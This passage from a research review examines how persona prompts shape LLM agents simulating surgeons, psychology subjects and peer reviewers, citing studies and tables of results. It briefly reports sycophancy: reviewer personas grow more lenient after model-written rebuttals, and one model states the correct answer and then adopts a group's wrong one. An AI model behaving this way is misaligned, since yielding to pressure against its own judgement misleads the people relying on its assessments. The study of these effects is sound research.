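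Keeping the expected behaviour out of a persona prompt is harder than it sounds. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction that names the behaviour from adhering to a persona that leaves it implicit. Many practical personas deliberately spell the behaviour out. *Deep Persona* (2026) scripts as much as possible because it assumes that any behaviour missing from the system prompt will degrade over time. That may suit a training exercise that needs a dependable character, but it leaves researchers little behaviour to study that the prompt hasn't already specified.

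The model's associations are a more serious problem. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only a simulated person's appetite for risk, then asked about unrelated preferences, such as whether the person would use a bright orange or a grey phone case. This shifted unrelated choices in all thirteen models tested. The shift may not be a mistake, since real risk-takers might like bright colours.

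Ren and colleagues then told the models that the person had no consistent colour preference. Across 477 test scenarios and two pairs of attributes, the unrelated choice still shifted by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of scenarios, depending on the model, and almost always in the same direction as before. Stating a definite preference stopped nearly all the shifts. The models could correctly report that the person had no colour preference and still choose as if the person had one, so asking an agent about its persona is a poor check on what it will do.

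These stray associations can distort results. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on the funds' brochures changed the estimated effect of risk appetite by 25.5 percentage points. If a skimmer persona gives papers low scores without being told to, a similar association may be the cause.

### Four ways to chair a surgical meeting

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) make the most careful attempt to separate instructions from inferences. They simulated a spine surgery department in which seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, a condition where wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. They first removed the treatment decision from each case report.

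Five agents presented the history, the scans, the risks and the prospects of treatment without surgery. Bai and colleagues generated these statements once per case and replayed them word for word in every run. A deputy and a rehabilitation physician then debated the case, and the chair decided whether to operate now, order more tests first, treat without surgery, postpone, or hold another round of discussion. Only the prompts of the chair and the deputy varied, so systematic differences between chairs had to come from those prompts.

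The no-persona chair was told to run the meeting "as you see fit". The others were autocratic, avoidant or consultative, and each had two versions. The *rules persona* gave instructions, which required an autocratic chair to rule quickly, reject objections briskly and leave out elaborate contingencies. The *trait-only persona* described character and motives, such as self-esteem that depends on being right, without using any word from a list that included "surgery", "test", "family" and "delay". Each case ran three times under each rules persona and under no persona, and twice under each trait-only persona, for 360 runs in all.

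| Behaviour | No persona | Autocratic, rules | Autocratic, traits | Avoidant, rules | Avoidant, traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 93% | 77.5% | 2% | 15% |
| Order more tests first | 42% | 7% | 22.5% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Tests ordered per run | 2.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Red flags not addressed | 50% | 72% | 50% | – | – |
| Plan has a fallback | 98% | 40% | 100% | – | – |
| Family brought into the decision | 0% | – | – | 78% | 7.5% |

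Under rules, the autocratic and avoidant chairs moved the decision to opposite extremes. The consultative chair chose to operate at once in 52% of runs, not detectably different from the result with no persona. The personas mostly changed when to operate. Even the avoidant chair intended eventual surgery in 88% of its rulings, and the other three always did.

Much of this is compliance, though the agents did not follow every rule. The avoidant chair was instructed to prefer the option without surgery, yet it chose that option in only 2 of 60 runs and ordered more tests in nearly all the rest. Bai and colleagues point out that people, including physicians, also tend to defer difficult choices.

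The trait-only personas kept 57% of the autocratic effect on operating now and 76% of the avoidant effect. Some of the remaining effect still closely followed the wording of the traits. The avoidant chair's traits included a tendency to "freeze" when a situation demanded a bold call, which nearly describes putting off surgery, so banning clinical words had not removed the idea of the outcome. The avoidant chair's extra tests are better evidence of inference, because its traits included a fear of complaints but nothing about checking. The pattern also resembles defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests to protect themselves from blame.

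Other traits in the persona descriptions did not show up in the chairs' behaviour. The autocratic chair's traits included an inclination to "stop weighing further evidence", but it left no more red flags unaddressed than the chair with no persona, and all its plans had a fallback. The avoidant chair was described as "drawn to spreading that weight across as many people as possible", but it brought the family into the decision in only 3 of 40 runs.

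Each missing behaviour would have broken a norm of good clinical practice. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may suppress such behaviour unless a prompt requires it, and propose repeating the experiment on models with less post-training. The rules may also have worked because they named actions. Either way, a persona that lists only traits could make bad chairs look better than they are by portraying them as hasty or hesitant but still conscientious.

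In one case, the autocratic chair matched the real surgeons' first decision, but that is no reason to think an autocrat ran the real meeting. The patient was a 75-year-old man who had trouble walking, with signs of both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair with no persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose the same neck operation every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. The real surgeons also began with that operation, but the man's walking continued to deteriorate, and they later treated the hydrocephalus.

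Personas also made the chair look more reliable. All three runs agreed in 50% of cases with no persona, 85% with the autocratic rules persona and 90% with the avoidant one. But if a chair that orders immediate surgery 93% of the time drew each ruling at random in those proportions, three runs would still agree in about 81% of cases. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.31 with no persona, 0.20 with the autocratic persona and 0.31 with the avoidant one. The personas shifted the threshold for operating but did not make the chair detectably better at distinguishing between cases.

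The main effects kept their direction when Bai and colleagues changed the model used for the chair and deputy, and when they reworded the rules. However, each check used only ten cases, with one run per condition. Because the chair spoke after the deputy, the design could not properly test whether an autocratic chair silences subordinates.

The larger gap is the lack of a human comparison. No real department discussed these cases under different chairs, and the published treatment was a single team's choice. Bai and colleagues predict from their results that leadership style in human departments should affect the order of tests and the time to surgery more than it affects whether surgery is planned. The experiment shows what two models infer from a description of a chair, but the accuracy of those inferences is unknown until someone checks them against meeting records.

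### When the model already knows the experiment

Training text includes descriptions of famous psychology experiments and their findings. An agent may therefore reproduce a human bias because the prompt resembles one of those experiments, even if the prompt doesn't mention the result.

Bose built PsyAgentBench to detect this. The benchmark runs classic experiments and varies whether the prompt names the experiment or presents it as a routine task, and whether the material is the textbook version or a rewritten one with the same structure and invented content. If a bias appears only when the experiment is named, the model may be acting out the known result, and if it appears only with the textbook material, it may come from memory.

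The clearest result concerns Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which participants heard a group of actors all give the same wrong answer before judging which of several lines matched another in length. They went along with the group about 37% of the time. gpt-oss-120B never did so when the prompt described a routine task. When the prompt named the experiment, the model conformed in 83.3% of trials with the textbook lines and 39.2% with rewritten material. In some answers, it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer instead.

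The 39.2% is almost exactly the human rate, so a researcher who had run only that condition could have reported a match in both direction and size. The match would have disappeared when the prompt stopped naming the experiment. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, conformed in 46.2% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and gave it an agreeable persona, but in only 3.8% with rewritten material. This drop suggests that the model was recalling the textbook case.

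Other biases behaved differently in gpt-oss-120B:

- **Anchoring** is the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. On an index where 0 means no pull and 1 means adopting the number outright, people score about 0.49. The model scored 0 on facts it knew and 0.90 or more on invented quantities, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. With an invented quantity, the number was the only information available, so using it may have been reasonable.
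- **Framing** makes people favour a sure option more when the same outcomes are described as gains than as losses. The difference is about 50 percentage points in people. It was 2 points in the model when the experiment was unnamed, 62 when it was named, and 79 when it was named and rewritten.
- **Sunk cost** is the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent. It raises people's rate of continuing by about 35 points and had essentially no effect on the model in any condition.

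The rise in framing on rewritten material is evidence against simple recall of the textbook numbers, but the model might still have learned what framing experiments are expected to find and produced answers to match. Naming an experiment may also work as an instruction, and Bose did not test whether a wrong name would produce the wrong bias. Apart from conformity, the results come from one model, and the rewritten framing test used a single scenario. These results still show that the question of whether a model has human biases has no single answer, even for one model.

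Models seem to recognize the purpose of a simulation often. In the PIMMUR audit, six recent models inferred it from the instructions in 65.2% of cases. This does not prove that recognition changed the agents' behavior. In Bose's experiment, familiar lines produced no conformity until the prompt named the study.

Researchers disagree about how much contamination rules out. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised a simulation in which pairs of agents earned rewards for choosing the same word and the whole group settled on a shared one. They objected that the models may have known the game and its outcome. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) argues that contamination does not preclude real group dynamics, and points to two further findings, a collective bias and a critical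 mass effect. This is again the argument from unstated consequences. It supports those findings better than the agreement itself, because a model could know that groups converge without knowing which word they converge on. Even so, it defends a claim about groups of models, and extending that claim to people would need human evidence.

### Asking a model to act human

The conditions test requires a bias whose strength is known to change with circumstances. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, measured such changes in 1,648 people and then tried to reproduce them with models. Each person talked to a chatbot and then faced one of six choice problems. Three of the problems involved framing, and the other three tested status quo bias, the preference for whichever option is presented as the current one.

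In half of the conversations, the questions before the choice were easy ("Do you like listening to pop music?"). In the rest, people had to compare a chain of artists, each defined by the fees and ratings of earlier ones, and remember the last one, which they found much more demanding. The added cognitive load strengthened two of the framing effects but had no detectable effect on status quo bias.

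Pilli and Nallur gave models each participant's demographic details and the conversation up to the choice. The minimal prompt described the model as a participant in a research study. Another prompt told it to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases and to rely on intuition. The table shows the effects for GPT-4.1, first after an easy conversation and then after a demanding one, measured by Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions. A value of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The maximum is about 3.14, when everyone chooses an option in one condition and nobody does in the other.

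| Choice problem | People | Minimal prompt | Told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing: risky choice | 0.21 → 0.73 | 1.77 → 2.45 | 0.69 → 0.81 |
| Framing: attribute | 0.29 → 0.14 | 0.65 → 0.24 | 1.17 → 0.93 |
| Framing: goal | 0.23 → 0.57 | 2.22 → 1.98 | 0.35 → 0.74 |
| Status quo: budget | 0.78 → 0.79 | 1.50 → 0.89 | 2.78 → 2.78 |
| Status quo: investment | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.15 → 0.01 | 2.77 → 2.76 |
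| Status quo: job offer | 0.46 → 0.58 | 2.78 → 2.77 | 2.19 → 2.63 |

With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people in 9 of the 12 cells on whether a significant bias appeared. Like people, it showed no bias in the investment problem, where an agent that simply acted out textbook results would probably have shown one. It matched the size of people's biases much less closely. In the job-offer problem, people showed a moderate bias, while the model's was close to the maximum.

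Telling the model to be biased lowered its accuracy to 7 of 12. In the investment problem, where people showed almost no status quo bias, *h* rose to about 2.8, roughly the value if 99% chose an option when it was the status quo and 1% chose it when it was not. But the same instruction reduced the goal-framing effect from far above the human level to near it, so telling the model to be biased evidently does not strengthen every bias.

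Pilli and Nallur report in their abstract that the models reproduced the human interaction between load and bias, but the results support a weaker claim. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly showed a stronger risky-choice effect after the demanding conversation. However, its goal-framing effect moved in the wrong direction, and its budget effect fell sharply while people's stayed the same. Pilli and Nallur also correlated the changes in people with the changes in seven models under three prompts. The highest of these 21 correlations was 0.77, for GPT-4.1 when told to be biased, and it was not significant at the 5% level. GPT-5 produced an equally strong negative correlation. Each correlation was based on only six choice problems, so chance could easily explain both results.

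A plausible reason for the failure is that the demanding conversation taxed people's working memory, while a model reading the transcript need not be under comparable strain. The model has to infer how strain affects people or be given a description of the effects.

The models also made little use of what individual participants had said. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) looked more closely at part of the same data, from the 1,100 people who had faced the status quo problems. GPT-4.1 predicted individual choices with a precision of up to 68.5%. When they replaced the participants' side of the conversation with random text, precision dropped only slightly. The model's predictions therefore depended mostly on what people tend to choose in that problem and little on the individual participant.

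This makes it hard to pass the spread test by running the same model many times. Bose encountered the problem in an experiment on false consensus, the human tendency to overestimate how many others share one's preferences. The agents appeared to have the opposite bias, underestimating agreement by 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points. Their estimates were reasonable for a human group, but the answers all came from one model and agreed with one another far more than people's would. Likewise, a hundred runs of one critic prompt are more like repeated answers from a single critic than answers from a hundred different critics.

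## Critic, optimist and expert: instructed severity and focus

Severity is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell stronger papers from weaker ones, so a reviewer who gives low scores may still be an excellent judge. A critic persona is an instruction to be severe, but a model may follow it by giving every paper the same low score.

Suppose a panel gives four papers average scores of 3, 5, 6 and 8. A harsh human reviewer gives them 2, 4, 5 and 7. A model told to be a critic gives each paper an average of 4.5 over repeated runs.

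| | Paper A | Paper B | Paper C | Paper D | Average | Pairs in the panel's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | – |
| Harsh human | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 of 6 |
| Instructed critic | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 of 6 (all tied) |

Both reviewers have a severity offset of one point. An area chair who knew this could add a point to each of the human's scores and recover the panel's exactly. Adding a point to the critic's scores would give all four papers 5.5, which provides no information about any of them. A study that compared only average scores would still find the critic a perfect match for the harsh human.

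Accept/reject verdicts can also hide the difference. Suppose a paper needs 5.5 for acceptance. The panel accepts papers C and D, the harsh human accepts only D, and the critic accepts nothing. If the human were three points harsher than the panel, with scores of 0, 2, 3 and 5, they would still rank all the papers correctly but would reject all four, as the critic does. When a reviewer's scores all fall on one side of the line, the verdicts don't show whether the reviewer has an extreme threshold or cannot tell the papers apart.

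### A critic that rejects almost everything

This problem arises in *ReviewerToo* (October 2025), where Sahu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, review 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The conference had accepted 893 of them, and the other 1,070 had been rejected or withdrawn, or had failed an initial check. Each simulated reviewer received the paper, ICLR's reviewing guidelines, a summary of related work and one of thirteen personas.

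The critical persona looks for flaws and doubts claims of novelty. The permissive persona assumes good faith and stresses a paper's strengths. The default persona follows the guidelines without a strong bias. Most of the other personas have a focus but no set stance. The empiricist examines datasets and baselines, the theorist examines the logic of the ideas, and the pedagogical reviewer focuses on clear writing.

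| Reviewer | Verdicts matching the conference | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 53.6% | 50.1% |
| Permissive | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| Default | 70.6% | 71.5% |
| Theorist | 71.9% | 72.1% |
| Pedagogical | 70.3% | 68.9% |
| Empiricist | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| All personas, combined by a meta-reviewer | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| Average human | 83.9% | 84.1% |

Macro recall is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who rejects everything gets 0% and 100%, which average to 50%. Accepting everything also gives 50%, as does tossing a coin. Rejecting every paper in this sample would match the conference's decisions about 54% of the time, which is close to the critical persona's accuracy. Accepting every paper would match them about 46% of the time, which is close to the permissive persona's accuracy.

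The critical persona therefore rejected nearly every paper, while the permissive one accepted nearly all of them. The critic's macro recall of 50.1% implies that it accepted only about two of the papers that ICLR accepted. Both personas followed their instructions to an extreme. By contrast, few human reviewers at NeurIPS were even a full point harsher than average, and a reviewer who was one point harsher would still score most strong papers above the acceptance threshold.

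The few exceptions hint at whether the personas could still tell good papers from bad. Macro precision averages the share of a reviewer's acceptances that are right and the share of its rejections that are right, and for the critic it was 76.8%. Only about 54% of the critic's rejections were right, so practically all its acceptances must have been. But it accepted only about two papers, and could easily have been right about both by luck. The permissive persona's figures imply that it rejected about six papers, all of which the conference had also rejected. Picking papers at random would achieve that only about one time in forty, so the persona may have kept some ability to recognise very bad papers while setting its bar so low that almost nothing fell below it. Numerical scores might settle the question, but the simulated reviewers gave only categories, from desk rejection to oral presentation.

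Sahu and colleagues also report that the critical and permissive personas had near-zero agreement with other reviewers, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. This adds little, because giving nearly every paper the same verdict guarantees a kappa near zero. If one reviewer rejects every paper and another rejects 60%, they agree on 60% of papers. That is also the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero however good the second reviewer is.

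Another model compared pairs of reviews for depth, clarity, balance and usefulness, and it also rated the critic's reviews poorly. On the resulting chess-style scale, the critical persona scored 423, the default 1136 and the average human review only 540. At those ratings, the critic should beat the default in about one comparison in sixty. Part of the critic's low score again comes from following instructions, since a reviewer told to look for flaws will lose points for balance.

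### What a focus changes

The personas with a focus avoided these extremes, which makes it possible to estimate their severity and discrimination separately. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people notice faint signals, offers a formula:

*d′ = z(share of good papers accepted) − z(share of bad papers accepted)*

Here *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who accepts good and bad papers at the same rate has a *d′* of 0. Becoming stricter or more lenient doesn't change a reviewer's *d′* if their impressions of good and bad papers follow bell curves of equal width. The formula doesn't work when a share is 0% or 100%, so it can't be used for the critical persona.

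The table applies it to three personas, treating ICLR's decisions as the truth about which papers were good. The percentages are the shares of ICLR's accepted and rejected papers that each persona accepted, before and after it read a rebuttal. (Sahu and colleagues label the underlying figures as error rates, but they agree with the paper's other results only as shares of papers judged correctly.)

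| Persona | Before: accepted / rejected papers | After: accepted / rejected papers | *d′* before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorist | 76% / 32% | 88% / 56% | 1.2 → 1.0 |
| Pedagogical | 49% / 11% | 76% / 50% | 1.2 → 0.7 |
| Empiricist | 45% / 13% | 74% / 52% | 1.0 → 0.6 |

Before the rebuttal, the theorist persona was far more lenient than the pedagogical reviewer but equally good at distinguishing between papers. A strict and a lenient human could differ in the same way. Neither persona's description mentions leniency, so the prompts did not explicitly ask for this difference. Nobody has checked whether human theorists are more lenient than human reviewers who care about clear writing.

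The rebuttals made all three personas more generous. The pedagogical reviewer had accepted 11% of the papers that ICLR rejected, and after the rebuttals it accepted 50% of them. The reviewers also became worse at telling papers apart, since a lower bar alone would not explain the fall in *d′*. Sahu and colleagues suspect sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to whoever it is talking to.

gpt-oss-120b also wrote the authors' rebuttals and could propose revisions such as releasing code, so the effect might be different with real authors. Still, human reviewers seem harder to persuade. On the contested papers in the ICML 2020 trial, the average score barely changed over the discussion period.

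The best result came from a meta-reviewer, an agent in the role of area chair, which read all the personas' reviews and matched the conference's decision on 81.8% of papers. A majority vote among the same personas reached 75.1%. Much of the difference may come from the meta-reviewer checking the reviewers' claims against the paper and discarding unsupported ones. The variety of personas may also have helped, but a fair test would have the same meta-reviewer read thirteen reviews by the default persona, and none of the study's baselines does this.

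The human figure of 83.9% is somewhat inflated because those reviewers' scores influenced the decisions that the study compares them with, while the simulated reviewers' scores did not.

### The baseline that a persona pushes against

A critic persona changes a model's default scores, which are often too high. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5-mini score 1,441 papers from ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022. The model's scores averaged 6.86, while human reviewers' scores averaged 5.70. The model gave ICLR papers that people had rated 3.5 about 2.5 points more, and those rated 7.5 about a third of a point less. This reduced the four-point gap between the two groups to about 1.2 points.

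Some of that shrinkage would happen with human reviewers too. A paper with a very low average has often drawn unusually harsh reviewers, and a new panel would tend to score it higher. In the NeurIPS 2014 experiment, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55, so papers that one committee scored four points apart would typically be about 2.2 points apart on the other. The model's gap of 1.2 points is still smaller, although the comparison is rough because the conferences and years differ.

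The size of the inflation depends heavily on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested twelve models on 898 papers. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.81 points above human reviewers and GPT-5.4 scored 0.54 points below them. If a critic persona lowered each model's scores by 1.5 points, Llama would still score about 0.3 points above human reviewers, and GPT-5.4 would score about two points below them.

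A newer comparison also breaks down models' ratings by paper quality. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave three models the same 300 ICLR 2026 papers, 100 from each outcome. Posters are ordinary acceptances, and oral presentations are for the papers the conference rates most highly. The table shows median ratings.

| ICLR's decision | Humans | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
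|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Oral | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none gave detectably different ratings to orals and posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude were about as severe as people on rejected papers and harsher on orals, while Gemini was more generous throughout. People had an advantage in this comparison because the conference had used their ratings to choose the orals. The models' ratings were also coarser, since each model gave one rating from a list of even numbers, whereas the human figure averages several reviewers. Even so, a researcher who built an optimist on Gemini would start with a model that already gave the typical rejected paper a passing score.

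Some models without a persona come close to human ratings. In *PRAIB*, a benchmark of reviewing behaviour, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) compared five models with human reviewers on 1,000 papers. The models' ratings were generally higher and less varied. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Human reviewers reached 0.34 at ICLR, GPT-5 0.36 and DeepSeek-V3 only 0.14. The same persona might therefore make DeepSeek-V3 more human-like and GPT-5 less so.

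### Asking for the most critical reviewer

Zhu and colleagues also tested a critic by telling GPT-5-mini to review as the "most critical reviewer on a top-tier program committee" and to assume that most submissions were mediocre or flawed. For comparison, they ran the model without this instruction, and with one reference paper for each score, so that a paper would earn an 8 only if it was better than the example of an 8. The table shows how often the model gave each score to the ICLR papers. The bottom rows are calculated from those percentages.

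| | No reference papers | With reference papers | Most critical reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| Score of 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| Score of 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| Score of 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |
| Average score | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Chance that two papers tie | 53% | 38% | 56% |

The instruction lowered the average score by about a point and a half compared with no reference papers, but the resulting reviewer was hardly harsh. Its average of 5.8 is close to the 5.7 that human reviewers gave across both conferences, and it gave 80% of papers at least a 6, which is marginally above the acceptance threshold on ICLR's scale. Judged only by averages, "most critical reviewer" might seem the right prompt for simulating an ordinary human.

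The scores also bunched together. More than half of all pairs of papers would tie under the critic prompt, so the reviewer could not rank them. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether the remaining differences put the papers in a sensible order. Reference papers lowered the scores less but spread them out more, so giving examples of each score looks like a better way to correct a model that scores too high than telling it to be tough.

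The critic in *ReviewerToo* rejected nearly every paper, while this one gave nearly every paper mild approval. The two studies used different models, prompt wordings and ways of recording the verdict, and any of these might explain the difference. A finding about "the critic persona" therefore applies only to the prompt and model tested until someone repeats it with others.

### Strictness when there is a right answer

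A persona has wide latitude in scoring papers, because a paper has no known correct score. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, tested strict and lenient prompts on a task with an answer key. Small language models judged whether another model's solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning were correct. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the solution, and made 64,824 judgements under each prompt. It either answered at once or reasoned first.

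| Judge | No persona | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, immediate | 86.8% | 86.7% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned | 83.7% | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Phi-4-mini, immediate | 88.2% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Phi-4-mini, reasoned | 87.6% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, immediate | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoned | 87.9% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

The lenient prompt lowered Llama's accuracy by ten percentage points, and the strict prompt lowered Phi-4-mini's by twelve when it reasoned first. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changed. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a lenient prompt leads a weak judge to accept any reasonable attempt, while a strict one leads it to reject correct answers. That is plausible, but accuracy alone does not show whether the new mistakes were wrong solutions accepted or right ones rejected.

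They also warn that longer reasoning can make a judge easier to sway, and the Phi-4-mini results support this. The gap between its best and worst accuracy across the study's six personas grew from 1.1 points to 11.7 when it reasoned. But reasoning narrowed the gap for two of the five judges, including Llama.

A judge whose marks stay the same under a severity prompt is useful for marking answers, and arguably realistic, since even a strict teacher has to accept a correct sum. But Qwen3-14B's stability may not carry over to scoring papers, where a critic prompt can change how much a missing experiment counts without contradicting any known fact.

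### Job titles and expert reviews

Scores can shift even when a persona does not mention severity. In *PeerCheck*, where models reviewed papers under different career roles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of giving a score of 8 was 57.7% higher as a PhD student and 53.5% higher as a professor than with no assigned role. GPT-4o's rate rose most as an industry expert, by 51.3%, while DeepSeek-V3's rose by at most 20.5% under any role.

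These increases meet one requirement for evidence about people, because a job title does not specify a score. They meet only that one, because the study did not compare the simulated students and professors with real ones. Which role gives higher scores also varies between models. If the effects reflected how PhD students really review, different models would probably show similar effects. It is at least as likely that a role moves each model away from its default character, with different results for each model.

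The roles affected focus more predictably. When prompted as an industry expert, GPT-4o wrote more about scalability and real-world use. This matches the stereotype of an industry reviewer, which may also be accurate.

An expert persona ought to change what a reviewer notices as well as the score. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, studied this by sorting the individual points in reviews. For their main comparison, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B reviewed 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 under a standard prompt. It also reviewed 600 of these papers under an expert prompt that emphasised importance, theoretical contribution, robustness, alternative explanations, and whether the evidence supported the claims.

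| Measure | Humans | Standard prompt | Expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses that concern ideas, significance or limitations | 45% | 38% | 41% |
| Depth of argument behind each weakness (1–5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| How far questions connect parts of the study (higher means more) | 2.80 | 3.17 | 3.59 |
| Questions that guide a revision | 44% | 36% | 31% |

For depth of argument, a bare claim scores 1, a criticism that offers evidence scores 2, and one that explains why the evidence matters scores 3. Even without the expert prompt, the model argued its points more fully than people did, and the prompt made its arguments much fuller still. The reviews became more systematic, but not more human-like in every respect.

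The prompt explicitly asked for attention to importance and theoretical contribution, but criticism of these rose by only three percentage points. The model already offered guidance for revision less often than the human reviewers did, and with this prompt it did so even less. It seems easier to make a model argue like an expert than to make it criticize the things an expert would.

The expert prompt did bring the model closer to people in the number of weaknesses it listed per review, which fell from about 13 with the standard prompt to fewer than 8, close to the human average of 7. A reader might reasonably prefer eight developed criticisms to thirteen brief ones, and Yang and colleagues do not treat distance from human reviews as a measure of poor quality.

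The measurements need some caution because Gemma also did the sorting. Its judgments of whether a criticism was reasoned matched human labels for 65% of weaknesses (kappa 0.31), compared with 89% for Qwen3-32B (kappa 0.73). Most differences between people and the standard prompt kept the same direction when Yang and colleagues changed the models, so the general pattern is probably sound, but the exact depth scores are less reliable.

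The human column also averages all ICLR reviewers, who range from leading specialists to people reviewing outside their field. If real experts write longer arguments than other reviewers, the expert persona's reviews could be closer to theirs than the table suggests. Testing how well the persona matches real experts would require reviews from people with known expertise in each paper's subject.

Even without a persona, models focus on different weaknesses than human reviewers do. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clarity of presentation accounted for 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised, but only 5% of those raised by GPT-5-mini. Li and colleagues also found that nearly all of their twelve models neglected clarity. A persona instructed to focus on clear writing might therefore make a model's complaints more like an ordinary human reviewer's, even though the persona sounds like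 a specialist. The pedagogical reviewer in *ReviewerToo* would be a natural one to test, but its published results cover verdicts and overall quality, not the mix of complaints.

### Assigned critics and sincere ones

People also play the critic on request. Committees sometimes appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the majority, regardless of what the advocate believes. Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared this practice with real disagreement in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). Groups that faced a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups that faced a devil's advocate. Playing the role was less effective than sincere dissent even when the group knew that the advocate held the view. In related work, Nemeth and her colleagues found that a devil's advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for what they already believed.

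Like the devil's advocate in Nemeth's research, a critic persona is assigned to criticize, as are the malicious reviewers in the simulation by Jin and colleagues. But Nemeth studied how dissent affects the people who hear it, not how accurately the dissenter judges. Her participants also knew that the advocate was playing a role, whereas simulated reviewers usually see only a colleague's negative review, so they have no reason to discount it.

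A sincere critic's objections are informative because the same person would have praised a better paper. The model assigned a critical persona in *ReviewerToo* objected to nearly everything, so its rejections gave an area chair almost no information.

Researchers could get closer to sincere dissent by using different models instead of a critic persona. Models can disagree about the same papers with no persona in the prompt, as GPT-5.4 and Gemini did at ICLR 2026. For each paper, researchers could collect reviews from several models without personas, take the most negative one, and compare its effect on a simulated panel with the effect of an instructed critic's review that gives the same score.

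## Skimmer and bluffer: can a model act as if it had not read or did not know?

A model can be harsh about a paper while using everything in it, so a critic persona works with the full text. A skimmer persona is harder to simulate. Careless reviewers write short, vague reviews that would fit many other papers, and they miss details that a patient reader would find. A model can imitate the vague style by changing how it writes, but to miss those details it has to do without information in its prompt.

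The bluffer persona has the same problem, but worse. A human bluffer sounds surer than their reading justifies. When a model has the whole paper in its prompt and was trained on much of the field, its confidence may be justified. If so, the persona has only produced an expert review in a pompous tone.

### An error in the appendix

Suppose a paper's main theorem depends on a lemma whose proof, on page 31 in the appendix, contains a fatal error. A simulated skimmer reviews the paper and doesn't mention the error. The model may have noticed it and left it out because a person who only glanced at the paper would not have reached page 31. The proof may be so hard that the same model would have missed the error even without a persona. Or the software may never have given the model the appendix.

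All three skimmers could write identical reviews. A researcher could tell them apart by correcting the proof and rerunning each one many times. A skimmer that never received the appendix will give the same scores on average, because its input has not changed. If a skimmer with the full text now gives higher scores, the error had been affecting its judgement. If its scores don't change, the researcher can check the no-persona baseline. If the baseline catches the error, the model is able to find it, and the persona stopped the model from either looking for it or reporting it.

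Only the third skimmer is certain to miss the error because it has not read it. A language model takes in its whole prompt before it starts to answer, and it can draw on any part of that prompt for each word it writes. An instruction to skim may lead the model to use the appendix less or to reason less before it answers, but it changes the length and tone of the answer much more reliably. The skimmer whose rating falls in the simulation by Huang and colleagues and the irresponsible reviewer in the one by Jin and colleagues are only described as careless, so their results mainly reflect this effect on length and tone.

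School tests allow a cleaner experiment, because every question has a right answer and real children have already taken them.

### Fifth-graders who score 97%

*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (Balog and Bakken, 2026) used reading tests that 2,359 Norwegian children in grades 4 to 6 had taken at school. The children chose texts from random pairs and each answered about 30 multiple-choice, true-or-false and checkbox questions about them, giving 71,789 answers in all. Balog and Bakken divided the 80 classes into two halves, using one as the target for the simulation and the other to measure how much two groups of real children differ. The two halves differed very little, answering 68.7% and 66.1% of questions correctly.

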